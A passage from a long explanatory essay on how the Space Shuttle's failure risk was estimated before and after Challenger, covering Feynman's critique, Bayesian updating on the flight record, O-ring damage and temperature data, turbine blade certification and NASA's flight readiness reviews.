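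Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that the astronauts also knew the risk was probably much higher than the official analyses implied, because they had seen small things fail in flight, such as a cabin switch.

The sample was also small. Feynman describes his conversations at Rocketdyne and with the independent engineer as informal, and he does not say how many people he asked at Rocketdyne. He was trying to find out whether a gap existed, and a handful of people was enough for that, but not to establish what NASA's engineers as a whole believed. The interviews also took place after the accident, when it was easier to think of the Shuttle as dangerous. The Air Force review does not have that weakness, because it was finished in 1983.

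### The parts left out

Feynman concluded that the Shuttle flew with a chance of failure "of the order of a percent", and said it was difficult to be more accurate. His evidence suggests a figure a little higher. The two boosters together would contribute somewhat under 2 percent if special care were taken. The engines would add between 0.2 percent, using Feynman's minimum, and 0.5 percent, using the Marshall engineers' answers. The total from propulsion alone would be up to about 2.5 percent, or 1 in 40.

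He also examined the flight computers and was impressed. Four identical machines checked one another, with a fifth in reserve, and a separate team tested the software as a hostile customer would. He was less impressed by the sensors and the small steering jets, but gave no failure probability for any of this equipment. He did not make a similar study of the orbiter or the external tank.

Those omissions mattered because the Columbia accident involved both. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, a NASA-commissioned study in the early 1990s attributed about 10 percent of the Shuttle's total risk to the black tiles on the orbiter's underside. Adding that to a risk of 1 in 100 would raise it only to about 1 in 90. But the foam that struck Columbia hit a carbon panel, not a tile. NASA's later estimate of about 1 in 10 for the early flights implies that the engineers' figure was also far too low.

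## What 24 flights without a loss could show

By January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times and landed safely each time. This record only slightly favoured the confident managers over the worried engineers, because a vehicle that fails once in 100 flights will usually get through 24 of them without a loss.

### How likely the run was

Write *p* for the probability of losing the vehicle on one flight. The chance that a flight ends safely is then 1 − *p*. If every flight carries the same risk, and the outcome of one has no effect on the next, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is

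P(24 safe flights) = (1 − *p*)²⁴

The three estimates of the Shuttle's risk give these results:

- At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.99999²⁴, or about 0.9998.
- At 1 in 100, it is 0.99²⁴, or about 0.79.
- At 1 in 10, it is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08.

Dividing one of these chances by another gives a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For the management figure against the engineers' figure, it is

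0.9998 ÷ 0.7857 ≈ 1.27

An analyst revises an opinion by multiplying the starting odds by the Bayes factor. Someone who found the two figures equally believable before the first flight started with odds of 1 to 1. After 24 safe flights over nearly five years, the odds were 1.27 to 1 in favour of management's figure, so this person's probability for it had risen from 50 percent to 56 percent (1.27 ÷ 2.27).

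The evidence built up slowly because a safe flight was almost equally likely under the two hypotheses, with a probability of 99.999 percent under one and 99 percent under the other. Each success therefore shifted the odds by only about 1 percent. At that rate, it would take about 300 safe flights to reach odds of 20 to 1.

The 24 flights without a loss were evidence against a risk as high as 1 in 10 per flight. That record was about 12 times more probable under the management figure, and about 10 times more probable under the engineers' figure, than under a risk of 1 in 10. An analyst in 1985 who had suspected a risk of 1 in 10 would have had good reason to lower that estimate but not to rule it out, because a risk that high would still produce 24 flights without a loss about 8 percent of the time.

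### The highest risk the record allowed

A second way to use the record is to ask how high the risk could have been. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a run this good would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The upper limit is about 1 in 8.5. The retrospective estimate of 1 in 10, the highest of the three figures, is below that limit, so all three were compatible with the record by the usual standard.

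The rule of three approximates the limit as 3 divided by the number of trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the equation above becomes 24*p* ≈ 3, which gives 1 in 8. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and might conclude that they never would. They gave it for series of more than 30 cases. For the Shuttle's 24 flights, its result is slightly too high but close enough for a quick check.

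Feynman's appendix gives a rougher limit. He wrote that a string of perfect flights shows only that the failure probability is likely to be below one in the number of flights so far, or 1 in 24 here. If the risk had been exactly 1 in 24, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 36 percent, so a word much stronger than "likely" would not be justified.

None of these limits is an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the known risk of the old dye. But the lack of serious reactions is no reason to conclude that the new dye was probably 12 times as dangerous. Similarly, a critic of NASA could not have used the 24 flights to argue that the Shuttle's risk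 was 1 in 8.5.

The same equation gives the number of safe flights that NASA would have needed to support its own figure. For 1 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence:

0.99999ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,600

By 1989 NASA had never launched more than nine Shuttles in a year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Round Trip to Orbit* (1989), a study for Congress. At nine a year, 300,000 flights would take about 33,000 years. Even showing that the risk was no higher than the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 would have taken 299 flights without a loss, more than twice as many flights as the Shuttle ever made.

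A very low failure rate can be correct even if there have been too few flights to confirm it. The evidence for it then has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the parts and a calculation that combines the results. NASA had no such calculation to support its figure of 1 in 100,000.

### Laplace's rule and the starting point

To get a single probability for the 25th flight, an analyst needs some opinion about the risk before the first one. Statisticians call this opinion a prior. The best-known formula, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is the rule of succession:

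P(loss on the next flight) = (losses so far + 1) ÷ (flights so far + 2)

After 24 safe flights, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 26 chance that the next flight will fail. Laplace himself applied the rule to about 5,000 years of sunrises and got a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Safety engineers still use the formula, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls a common way to estimate how often a system fails when needed.

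Laplace's rule follows from a seemingly neutral prior that treats every risk between 0 and 100 percent as equally plausible. That prior implies an even chance that the first Shuttle flight would end in disaster and an even chance that the Shuttle would lose more than half of all its flights, and nobody at NASA believed the risk was close to that high.

Other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. One that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended puts more weight on risks near 0 and near 100 percent, and gives a risk of 1 in 50 after the same 24 flights. A more extreme one gives zero. Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when the event has never happened, although in many problems it hardly matters because the data soon outweigh it. They recommend a prior that reflects what the analyst knows.

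They also explain that, in the family of priors they use, an opinion about the risk works like an imaginary flight record that the analyst adds to the real one. Laplace's prior is equivalent to having already seen one loss in two flights. Someone who expected the Shuttle to do about as well as a mature solid rocket, but was quite unsure, might start with one loss in 50 imaginary flights, while someone more certain might start with 20 losses in 1,000.

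| Imaginary record before the first flight | Estimate before flight 1 | After 24 safe flights | After the loss on flight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loss in 2 flights (Laplace) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 13.5 |
| Half a loss in 1 flight (Jeffreys) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 17 |
| 1 loss in 50 flights | 1 in 50 | 1 in 74 | 1 in 37.5 |
| 20 losses in 1,000 flights | 1 in 50 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 loss in 100,000 flights | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,024 | About 1 in 50,000 |

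The last row describes a manager who holds the 1 in 100,000 figure as firmly as if 100,000 flights had already taken place. The 24 successes barely change this manager's estimate, so the estimate could not have come from them. Losing Challenger only doubles it to 1 in 50,000, because the prior gives almost no probability to a true risk of 1 in 100. To justify such a firm belief, the manager would have needed evidence worth about 100,000 flights.

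### Adding the loss of Challenger

The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is

P(24 safe flights, then a loss) = (1 − *p*)²⁴ × *p*

The extra factor of *p* changes the comparison completely. Under the engineers' figure, a loss on any given flight is 1,000 times more probable than under the management figure, which overwhelms the small advantage that management had gained from the successes. The whole sequence of 25 flights favours 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000 by

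0.00786 ÷ 0.00001 ≈ 786

or nearly 800 to 1. Suppose someone had begun 99.9 percent sure that management was right and had given the remaining 0.1 percent to the engineers. After the accident, this person would have been only 56 percent sure.

An analyst who began by giving each of the three figures a one-third chance would have changed their mind as follows.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 24 safe flights, then a loss | Belief after flight 24 | Belief after flight 25 |
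|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9998 | 0.00001 | 53.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.786 | 0.00786 | 42.1% | 49.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.080 | 0.00798 | 4.3% | 50.3% |

Before the accident, this analyst would have put the chance of losing the next flight at about 1 in 118, even though they thought the management figure was the most likely to be correct. The accident would have raised their estimate to about 1 in 18.

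If the true risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, as management claimed, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000. A defender of that figure could have called Challenger very bad luck. NASA's formal design goal was less ambitious. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that NASA intended each orbiter to have at least a 97 percent chance of surviving 100 flights. If only accidents could end an orbiter's life, that goal meant a risk of no more than about 1 in 3,300 per flight, because 0.9997¹⁰⁰ is about 0.97. Even at that risk, the odds against a loss in the first 25 flights would have been more than 130 to 1.

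After the accident, the flight record barely favored either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 as the risk of losing a shuttle on each flight. The 24 successes were about ten times more probable at the lower risk, but the loss was ten times more probable at the higher one, so the two effects nearly cancel. A risk of 1 in 25 fits the record best, but it makes that record less than twice as probable as either of the other rates does. The usual 95 percent interval for the risk runs from about 1 in 990 to 1 in 5.

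Anyone choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 in 1986 therefore had to look beyond the count of losses. Waiting for more flights would have been a bad way to find out, because it would have taken 32 more safe flights to favour 1 in 100 by 20 to 1, and if the risk was 1 in 10, NASA had a 97 percent chance of losing at least one of its three remaining orbiters along the way. Until better evidence arrived, a planner who found the two figures equally believable should have used their average, about 1 in 18, which is more than five times the lower risk. Better evidence could come from the damage on flights that had landed safely, which a count of losses ignores, and from the history of other rockets.

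### Borrowing the record of other rockets

Ullian's count of earlier solid rockets covered thousands of launches, compared with the Shuttle's 24. A second appendix to the National Academies review of NASA's risk methods suggests starting with the historical rate and adjusting for how the Shuttle's boosters differ. Its starting rate is the one Feynman used for a mature solid rocket, 1 in 50, or 1 in 25 for the pair of boosters. The second O-ring in each joint, a backup that many earlier rockets lacked, was a reason to lower the estimate, while the shape of the insulation around the joint was a reason to raise it.

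In 1992 two statisticians published a more formal version for the launch of Galileo, the plutonium-powered Jupiter probe, which the Shuttle finally launched in October 1989. They combined the failure records of five military solid-rocket programmes with the Shuttle's own record from before and after the Challenger accident. In some of their calculations, they used the spread of failure rates among the military programmes as the prior, their initial estimate of how often a solid-rocket programme's launches would fail. They then updated that estimate with the Shuttle's flight record.

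They estimated the probability of a catastrophic booster failure at 1 in 60, with a 90 percent interval from 1 in 578 to 1 in 21. Several variants of the method gave fairly similar central estimates but substantially different intervals, so the 1 in 60 estimate is more reliable than the interval's limits.

The Shuttle had flown 30 times before Galileo, with one loss. A standard 90 percent interval for the failure probability, based on that record alone, runs from about 1 in 585 to 1 in 7. The statisticians' interval, which also used the record of military rockets, has nearly the same lower limit, but its upper limit is only a third as high. The military rockets therefore added little information about how safe the Shuttle's boosters might be, but made it much less plausible that the boosters were extremely dangerous.

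Even the lowest failure probability in the statisticians' interval is about 170 times the 1 in 100,000 that NASA had assigned to a booster. The interval excludes the retrospective estimate of 1 in 10, but the two do not conflict, because the retrospective estimate covers every way of losing the vehicle and not just booster failure.

The statisticians knew about Challenger, but an analyst could have used the same kind of method before the accident. Starting from one loss in 50 imaginary flights and adding 24 successes gives an estimated failure probability of 1 in 74, which would have been a serious warning.

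The result depends on which rockets an analyst picks. NASA later counted 142 failures in 2,309 orbital launches worldwide between 1989 and 2017, and attributed about 5 percent of the failures to solid motors. That is roughly one solid-motor failure in 325 launches, a much lower rate than Ullian's. The rate among rockets that carried solid motors must be higher, since many rockets carried none. The later figures still suggest that solid rockets can be more reliable than the early history implied, but they don't support a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

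### Flights that were not alike

All of these calculations treat the Shuttle's flights as repeated trials with one fixed risk, but the flights differed in payload, weather, engine settings and the condition of the parts.

If risk varied between flights, a perfect record would always be slightly less likely than with the same average risk spread evenly, but this has little effect on how to judge the past record. Suppose the average risk over the 24 flights was 1 in 100, but all of it fell on a single flight, which had a 24 percent chance of disaster while the others had none. The chance of a perfect record would then be 76 percent instead of 79, and the Bayes factor favoring management's estimate over the engineers' would rise only from 1.27 to about 1.32.

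Launch conditions can matter greatly when predicting the risk of the next flight. Statisticians who later analysed 23 launches from before the accident estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 °F, close to the temperature at Challenger's last launch, and around 2 percent at 60 °F. No earlier Shuttle had launched in such cold, so the 24 successes did not directly test how the joints would behave that morning, and even a precise average from those milder days was the wrong estimate of the risk.

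The vehicle also changed. Fixing faults can make later flights safer than early ones, while worn parts or less strict inspections can make them more dangerous. A simple count of losses gives every flight equal weight, so it can misstate the current risk and cannot show whether that risk is rising or falling.

The redesign after the accident made this problem worse. NASA officials believed they had made the Shuttle more reliable by removing some of the ways it could fail, but the agency had not estimated how much more reliable it was. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the changes could also have introduced new ways to fail. For instance, engineers had added bolts to another booster joint, which created new places where hot gas might leak or a crack might spread.

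If the redesigned Shuttle was different enough to count as a new vehicle, the earlier flights could not count toward its record. By May 1989 it had flown safely four times. The Office calculated that those flights gave only 50 percent confidence that the risk was below about 1 in 6. Counting all 29 launches since 1981 lowered that limit to about 1 in 18, but required assuming that the old and new boosters were equally dangerous.

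## O-ring damage and Feynman's Russian-roulette objection

NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each launch, and engineers took the joints apart. By January 1986 they had examined the seals from 23 of the Shuttle's 24 flights (one pair of boosters was lost) and found heat damage on 14 of those flights. All 24 flights had ended safely, and NASA took this as a sign that the joints could tolerate the damage. Feynman compared that reasoning to Russian roulette.

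### How the joint was meant to seal

Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, based them on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets. The rim of each steel segment fitted into a U-shaped groove on the rim of the next, and two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint. Putty filled the space between the burning fuel and the rings.

The rings needed pressure to seal. At ignition, gas would press on the putty, which would compress the air behind it, and the air would push the first ring, called the primary, into the gap between the steel surfaces. If the primary ring leaked, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint in the same way. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

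In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They expected the pressure to close the gap in the joint that the rings had to seal, but it opened the gap by as much as 0.052 inches, a movement they called joint rotation. In December 1982 NASA formally accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the motor had reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. A leak past the primary ring after that point in the burn could therefore destroy the Shuttle.

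Hot gas damaged the rings in two ways. In impingement erosion, a narrow jet of gas from a hole in the putty burns away part of the surface of a ring that has already sealed. In blow-by, gas gets past a ring that has not yet sealed, and may burn away its edge. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the commission that a ring eroded much faster when gas was flowing past it, so it had to seal before it eroded too far.

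### The damage, flight by flight

A Shuttle had six field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site, and two nozzle joints, where the exhaust nozzles met the booster cases. The table, based on the commission's records, lists every flight before Challenger's last on which engineers found damage in these joints. "Heat marks" means signs of heat on a ring that had not eroded. In 1984 NASA switched from simple flight numbers to codes such as 41-B.

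| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Field joints | Nozzle joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70 °F | Erosion in one | None |
| STS-6 | April 1983 | 67 °F | None | Heat marks in both |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57 °F | Erosion in one | Erosion in one |
| 41-C | April 1984 | 63 °F | Heat marks in one | Erosion in one |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 70 °F | Erosion in one | Erosion and blow-by in one |
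| 51-C | January 1985 | 53 °F | Erosion and blow-by in two; secondary ring heated in one | Blow-by in both |
| 51-D | April 1985 | 67 °F | None | Erosion in both |
| 51-B | April 1985 | 75 °F | None | Erosion in both; blow-by and an eroded secondary ring in one |
| 51-G | June 1985 | 70 °F | None | Erosion and blow-by in both |
| 51-F | July 1985 | 81 °F | None | Heat marks in one |
| 51-I | August 1985 | 76 °F | None | Erosion in one |
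| 61-A | October 1985 | 75 °F | Blow-by in two | Erosion in one |
| 61-B | November 1985 | 76 °F | None | Erosion in both; blow-by in one |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 58 °F | Erosion in one | Erosion in one; blow-by in the other |

O-ring damage became much more common, and some of it was more serious. It rose from two of the first eight inspected flights to 12 of the next 15. Flight 51-C was the first on which hot gas got past the primary ring of a field joint. Boisjoly found the grease between the two rings blackened over more than 100 degrees of the booster's circumference. On 51-B, the primary ring in one nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches of rubber. The secondary ring held, but it eroded too.

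Thiokol partly explained the damage by the leak check before launch, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings. NASA raised the pressure of this check because the putty could hide a bad ring at low pressure, but the higher pressure made more holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through them. The commission found nozzle-ring damage on 12 percent of flights when the check used 50 pounds per square inch (psi), 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi.

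### Why survival was little comfort

Feynman compared relying on the Shuttle's record of safe landings to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one pull of the trigger has little reason to feel safe about the next. The design made no allowance for erosion or blow-by, so either one meant that the joint was not working as intended. Engineers did not fully understand the cause, and the damage varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint. Feynman argued that some future combination of conditions could therefore produce much worse damage.

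The weakest step in this argument is the claim that the cause was not understood, because the putty holes did explain how gas reached the rings. Thiokol's tests had also shown that damage was worse when the hole was small and the space behind it was large. But nobody could use this explanation to predict which joints would be damaged or how badly, so engineers could not set a reliable limit on the damage. Flight 51-A had no damage in these joints, while the next flight, 51-C, had damage in four of its eight joints at the same leak-check pressures.

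### The safety factor of three

Before Challenger's last flight, officials noted that the erosion on flight 51-C had gone only one-third of the way to the centre of the O-ring. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it all the way to its centre. Officials called this a safety factor of three.

Feynman answered with a comparison to a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or hidden flaws in the steel. If the expected load cracks a beam one-third of the way through, the bridge has failed to meet its design and does not have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing.

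The cutting experiment was evidence that a damaged ring could still seal, but it didn't show how much damage the next flight would cause. Officials had compared the ring's strength with the damage that occurred on one flight, rather than with the worst damage it was likely to suffer.

Earlier reviews had used a much thinner margin of about 5 percent. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, even at about three times the motor's pressure. Later tests raised the depth a ring could tolerate to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the commission that this was about two and a half times the deepest erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches. The new depth was only about 1.4 times Thiokol's predicted maximum of 0.090 inches.

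The erosion on 51-B was nearly twice that predicted maximum. Mulloy explained that the prediction applied only to a ring that had sealed, and that this ring had never sealed, a problem the 100 psi leak check had been too weak to reveal. His diagnosis was reasonable, but it meant that the predicted maximum was not a limit on erosion when a ring failed to seal. NASA raised the leak-check pressure for later nozzle joints to 200 psi, but hot gas also got past the primary ring in four nozzle joints that technicians had checked at that pressure.

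### A formula with a factor of two either way

Officials also relied on a mathematical model of erosion. It first calculated the heat that a gas jet would deliver to the ring, which Feynman thought was reasonable physics. It then assumed that

erosion = constant × heat^0.58

The exponent of 0.58 came from fitting a line to data for a similar material. With that exponent, doubling the heat would increase the erosion by a factor of 2^0.58, or about 1.5. Some data points were at twice the erosion the line predicted, and others were at half.

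Feynman objected only to "believing the answer" that such a formula gave. The scatter alone made it plausible that a ring would erode twice as much as predicted. The strength of the gas jet was also uncertain because it depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. Blow-by showed that a ring could leak with hardly any erosion, so even a perfect prediction of erosion would have missed some failures.

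These uncertainties could use up the whole safety factor of three. Suppose the model predicts erosion one-third of the way to the centre of the ring. If the true erosion is twice the prediction, it reaches two-thirds of the way. If the jet also delivers twice the expected heat, the erosion increases by another factor of 1.5 and reaches the centre, the depth at which the experimental ring failed:

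1/3 × 2 × 1.5 = 1

Doubling the heat is only an assumption for this example, but the officials had no good way to rule it out.

### Cracked turbine blades

Feynman found a similar problem in the main engines, where turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pump kept cracking. NASA seems to have started with a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for certifying aircraft engines. To approve an engine for a certain running time, the FAA required two sample engines to each run twice that long without a failure. It counted a cracked blade as a failure, which gave an extra margin of safety because a crack takes time to grow into a break.

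NASA gradually weakened the rule. It began certifying parts instead of whole engines, because technicians replaced parts so often. Inspectors then found cracked blades after the equivalent of as little as 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for those blades. It defended the limit by pointing out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. Half of that was 1,900 seconds, so 1,375 seemed cautious.

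But two other sets of blades that had run for at least 3,800 seconds together had 17 cracked blades. Inspectors had also already found a crack at the new limit. Their last inspection without one was at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have formed at any time after that. Keeping the factor of two and applying it to the shortest time would have given a limit of at most about 690 seconds.

NASA then stopped treating cracks as failures. Only a broken blade counted, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. NASA argued that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them and replace the blades before they broke. Feynman accepted that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades, and none of the blades had broken. But he doubted that anyone knew enough about how fast cracks grew to be sure that a blade could never break during a mission.

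NASA had a better case with the blade cracks than with O-ring erosion. Technicians could find a crack between flights and replace the blade, and engineers may already have solved the problem by changing the blades' shape and surface. O-ring erosion started and finished during a single launch, so no one could catch it before it became dangerous.

### Where the roulette comparison holds

The comparison with Russian roulette is unfair to NASA in one respect. Nobody knew the Shuttle's odds, so each safe flight was slight evidence that the risk was low. A player who has one bullet in a six-chamber revolver and spins the cylinder before every turn already knows the odds of being shot are always 1 in 6, and so learns nothing about them by surviving a turn.

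Suppose instead that the player thinks the revolver is equally likely to hold one bullet or three. The chance that the hammer hits a bullet on the first turn is 33 percent. If it falls on an empty chamber, one bullet becomes the more likely number, and the chance on the next turn drops to 29 percent. But O-ring erosion was more like the hammer hitting a bullet that fails to fire. In that case three bullets become more likely, and the chance on the next turn rises to 42 percent, even though the player has survived just as he would have with an empty chamber.

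The same idea can be applied to the Shuttle by splitting the risk from the joints into two parts:

P(loss) = P(damage) × P(loss given damage)

A safe flight with O-ring damage raises the estimate of how often damage occurs but lowers the estimate of how often damage is fatal. The estimated overall probability of failure can therefore rise or fall, depending on what the analyst expected beforehand.

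The table compares two hypothetical analysts who both start with a risk of 1 in 400. One expects damage to be rare but very dangerous, and the other expects it to be common but nearly harmless. Each adds the 23 inspected flights, seven of which had field-joint damage, to a hypothetical starting record.

| | Expects damage to be rare | Expects damage to be common |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary record of damage | 1 in 100 flights | 10 in 30 flights |
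| Imaginary record of losses | 1 in 4 damaged flights | 3 in 400 damaged flights |
| Risk before the first flight | 1 in 400 | 1 in 400 |
| Risk after 23 safe flights, if none had damage | 1 in 492 | 1 in 707 |
| Risk after 23 safe flights, 7 with damage | 1 in 169 | 1 in 423 |

For the analyst who expected damage to be rare, the final risk is

(1 + 7)/(100 + 23) × 1/(4 + 7) = 0.065 × 0.091 ≈ 0.0059

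The estimated chance of damage has risen by a factor of 6.5, while the estimated chance that damage is fatal has fallen by a factor of only 2.75, so the estimated risk has more than doubled during 23 flights without a loss. The analyst who expected damage on a third of all flights would find the same record mildly reassuring.

This is why it matters that the design did not allow for erosion. NASA and Thiokol started much closer to the first analyst's view, since they expected no hot gas to reach the rings. They could have moved to the second analyst's view if tests had shown that the damage was harmless and could not get much worse, but the safe landings alone didn't show that.

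Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that an analyst named Kaplan applied Bayes' theorem to the Shuttle's near misses before the Challenger accident and showed that they could have pointed to a much higher failure probability than NASA's risk analyses had given. NASA later developed a formal way to use this kind of evidence. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, by Maggio, Groen and colleagues, describes it as a bridge between risk models, which often rely on general failure statistics, and the problems seen in a real system, which provide evidence about the failures that are actually developing.

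### Damage and temperature

The damage record also contained a warning about cold weather. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers and managers held a three-hour conference call about the forecast launch temperature of 31 °F (about −1 °C). They looked at a graph of O-ring damage against temperature and concluded that it showed no temperature effect.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley describe the mistake in the introduction to their 1989 paper, an introduction that Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. The graph showed only the seven flights with field-joint damage, because people thought the flights without damage contained no information about temperature. The coldest flight, at 53 °F, had three damaged rings, but a flight at 75 °F had two, so the points made a rough U shape.

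All 16 flights without field-joint damage launched at 66 °F or above. The four coldest flights, at 63 °F or below, all had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights that engineers could inspect. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

The higher leak-check pressure might seem to explain this, because all four of the coldest flights came after NASA raised it to 200 psi for field joints. Separating the flights by both temperature and pressure suggests that temperature mattered more:

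| Flights with field-joint damage | Checked at 50 or 100 psi | Checked at 200 psi |
|---|---|---|
| 63 °F or below | No flights | 4 of 4 |
| 66 °F or above | 1 of 8 | 2 of 11 |

Among the warmer flights, the higher pressure made little difference. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) analyzed field-joint erosion more formally and also found a statistically significant effect of temperature but not of pressure. It did not rule out a pressure effect in the nozzle joints, where damage had increased sharply with pressure.

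Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley applied logistic regression to data from the 23 inspected flights to estimate how the probability of O-ring damage changed with temperature. One version of the model used the number of damaged primary rings among the six field joints, and another used only whether a flight had any damage. They then estimated how often damage would lead to a catastrophic leak.

They combined the two steps to estimate a risk of at least 13 percent at 31 °F and about 2 percent at 60 °F. They also gave a range of possible values for the risk at 31 °F, with an average of at least 16 percent.

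The National Academies analysis used the same kind of model and shows how the steps fit together. If *p* is the chance that a field joint's primary ring erodes and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, its equation for joints checked at 200 psi is

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = 8.3 − 0.17*t*

The estimated chance of erosion is about 1 percent at 75 °F, 33 percent at 53 °F and 95 percent at 31 °F. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 50 to 100 percent.

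Erosion alone would not destroy the Shuttle, so the analysis multiplied the probability of erosion by the chance of each later step. About 29 percent of eroded primary rings also had blow-by. Among field joints, the rate was two in seven with erosion and about 1.5 percent without it. When a primary ring had both erosion and blow-by, the secondary ring was damaged in two cases out of seven.

The last step was to estimate the chance that a damaged secondary ring would fail. No secondary ring had failed before Challenger's last flight, so this chance had to be judged. If it was 25 percent, the risk of a field-joint failure on a launch at 31 °F was between 1 and 12 percent. In July 1985 Boisjoly had written that if a field joint suffered the same kind of damage as the nozzle joint on 51-B, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint would hold. Taking that to mean a 50 percent chance of failure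 gives a range of about 2 to 22 percent. The National Academies committee offered its calculation only as an illustration, but even its lowest estimate, 1 percent, is 1,000 times the risk of booster failure that NASA had assumed.

The main statistical weakness is that 31 °F is far outside the data, since all the earlier flights took place between 53 °F and 81 °F. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) argues that logistic regression is unsuitable for predicting so far outside this range because it assumes that the same curve continues to apply. The paper's alternative combines the flight record with engineers' judgment and gives several answers, depending on how strong the effect of temperature might be. This criticism makes the exact figure of 13 percent less reliable, but gives no reason to think a launch at 31 °F was as safe as earlier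 ones.

### The problem of hindsight

A defender of NASA could argue that the statisticians looked at temperature because they already knew that cold had contributed to the accident. An analyst in 1985 might have checked putty type, leak-check pressure or many other variables. With that many variables, one would probably have seemed important by chance.

Chance is not a convincing explanation for the temperature pattern, even if an analyst had found it by testing several factors. If the analyst had tested ten unrelated factors, the probability of finding at least one pattern as unlikely as 1 in 250 would have been only about 4 percent.

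Engineers had also suspected before the accident that temperature affected the O-rings. In February 1985 Thiokol told NASA that cold had made the blow-by on 51-C more likely. It then tested how well O-rings kept contact with a metal surface that moved away from them, as the steel did when a booster ignited. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The Shuttle had flown safely at 75 °F, so losing contact in this test did not mean a joint would fail. But the test gave a physical reason, independent of the flight record, to expect more trouble in the cold.

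Hindsight is a bigger problem in choosing which part of the Shuttle to study. The booster joint was one of more than 2,000 items on NASA's critical list. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who approved flying without a dependable secondary seal, recalled the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". An analyst looking for danger in 1985 would have had many other problems to investigate, and some would have turned out to be harmless.

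Feynman's objection is less vulnerable to this criticism because it applies to any unexpected damage in a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, even if no one knew that temperature mattered. But if NASA had followed it strictly and stopped flying until it completely understood every such problem, it might rarely have flown.

The O-ring damage clearly called for action. The commission concluded that the damage history presented to NASA headquarters in August 1985 was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. The commission was also judging after the accident, but Boisjoly had warned in a July 1985 memo that a field-joint failure could kill the crew. He asked Thiokol to set up a team to fix the joints immediately.

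## How successful flights raised confidence inside NASA

NASA launched five Shuttle missions between Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 and Challenger's last flight. Before each one, NASA and its contractors held a Flight Readiness Review, a formal series of meetings at which officials could have stopped the launch. Officials never stopped a launch over the O-rings. They had come to expect burned O-rings during four years of safe landings.

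### How a known fault got permission to fly

The review had four levels. Thiokol first certified in writing that its boosters were ready. NASA's booster managers at Marshall then went over the evidence in up to five briefings and passed their conclusions to the programme manager at the Johnson Space Center. Finally, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters chaired a meeting about two weeks before launch.

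Managers could grant a waiver, which was formal permission to fly a part that broke NASA's rules. One rule required that most of the Shuttle's systems be able to fail without destroying the vehicle. The booster joints stopped meeting that rule in December 1982, when NASA accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup. Headquarters waived the rule for the joints in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Two managers told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied it.

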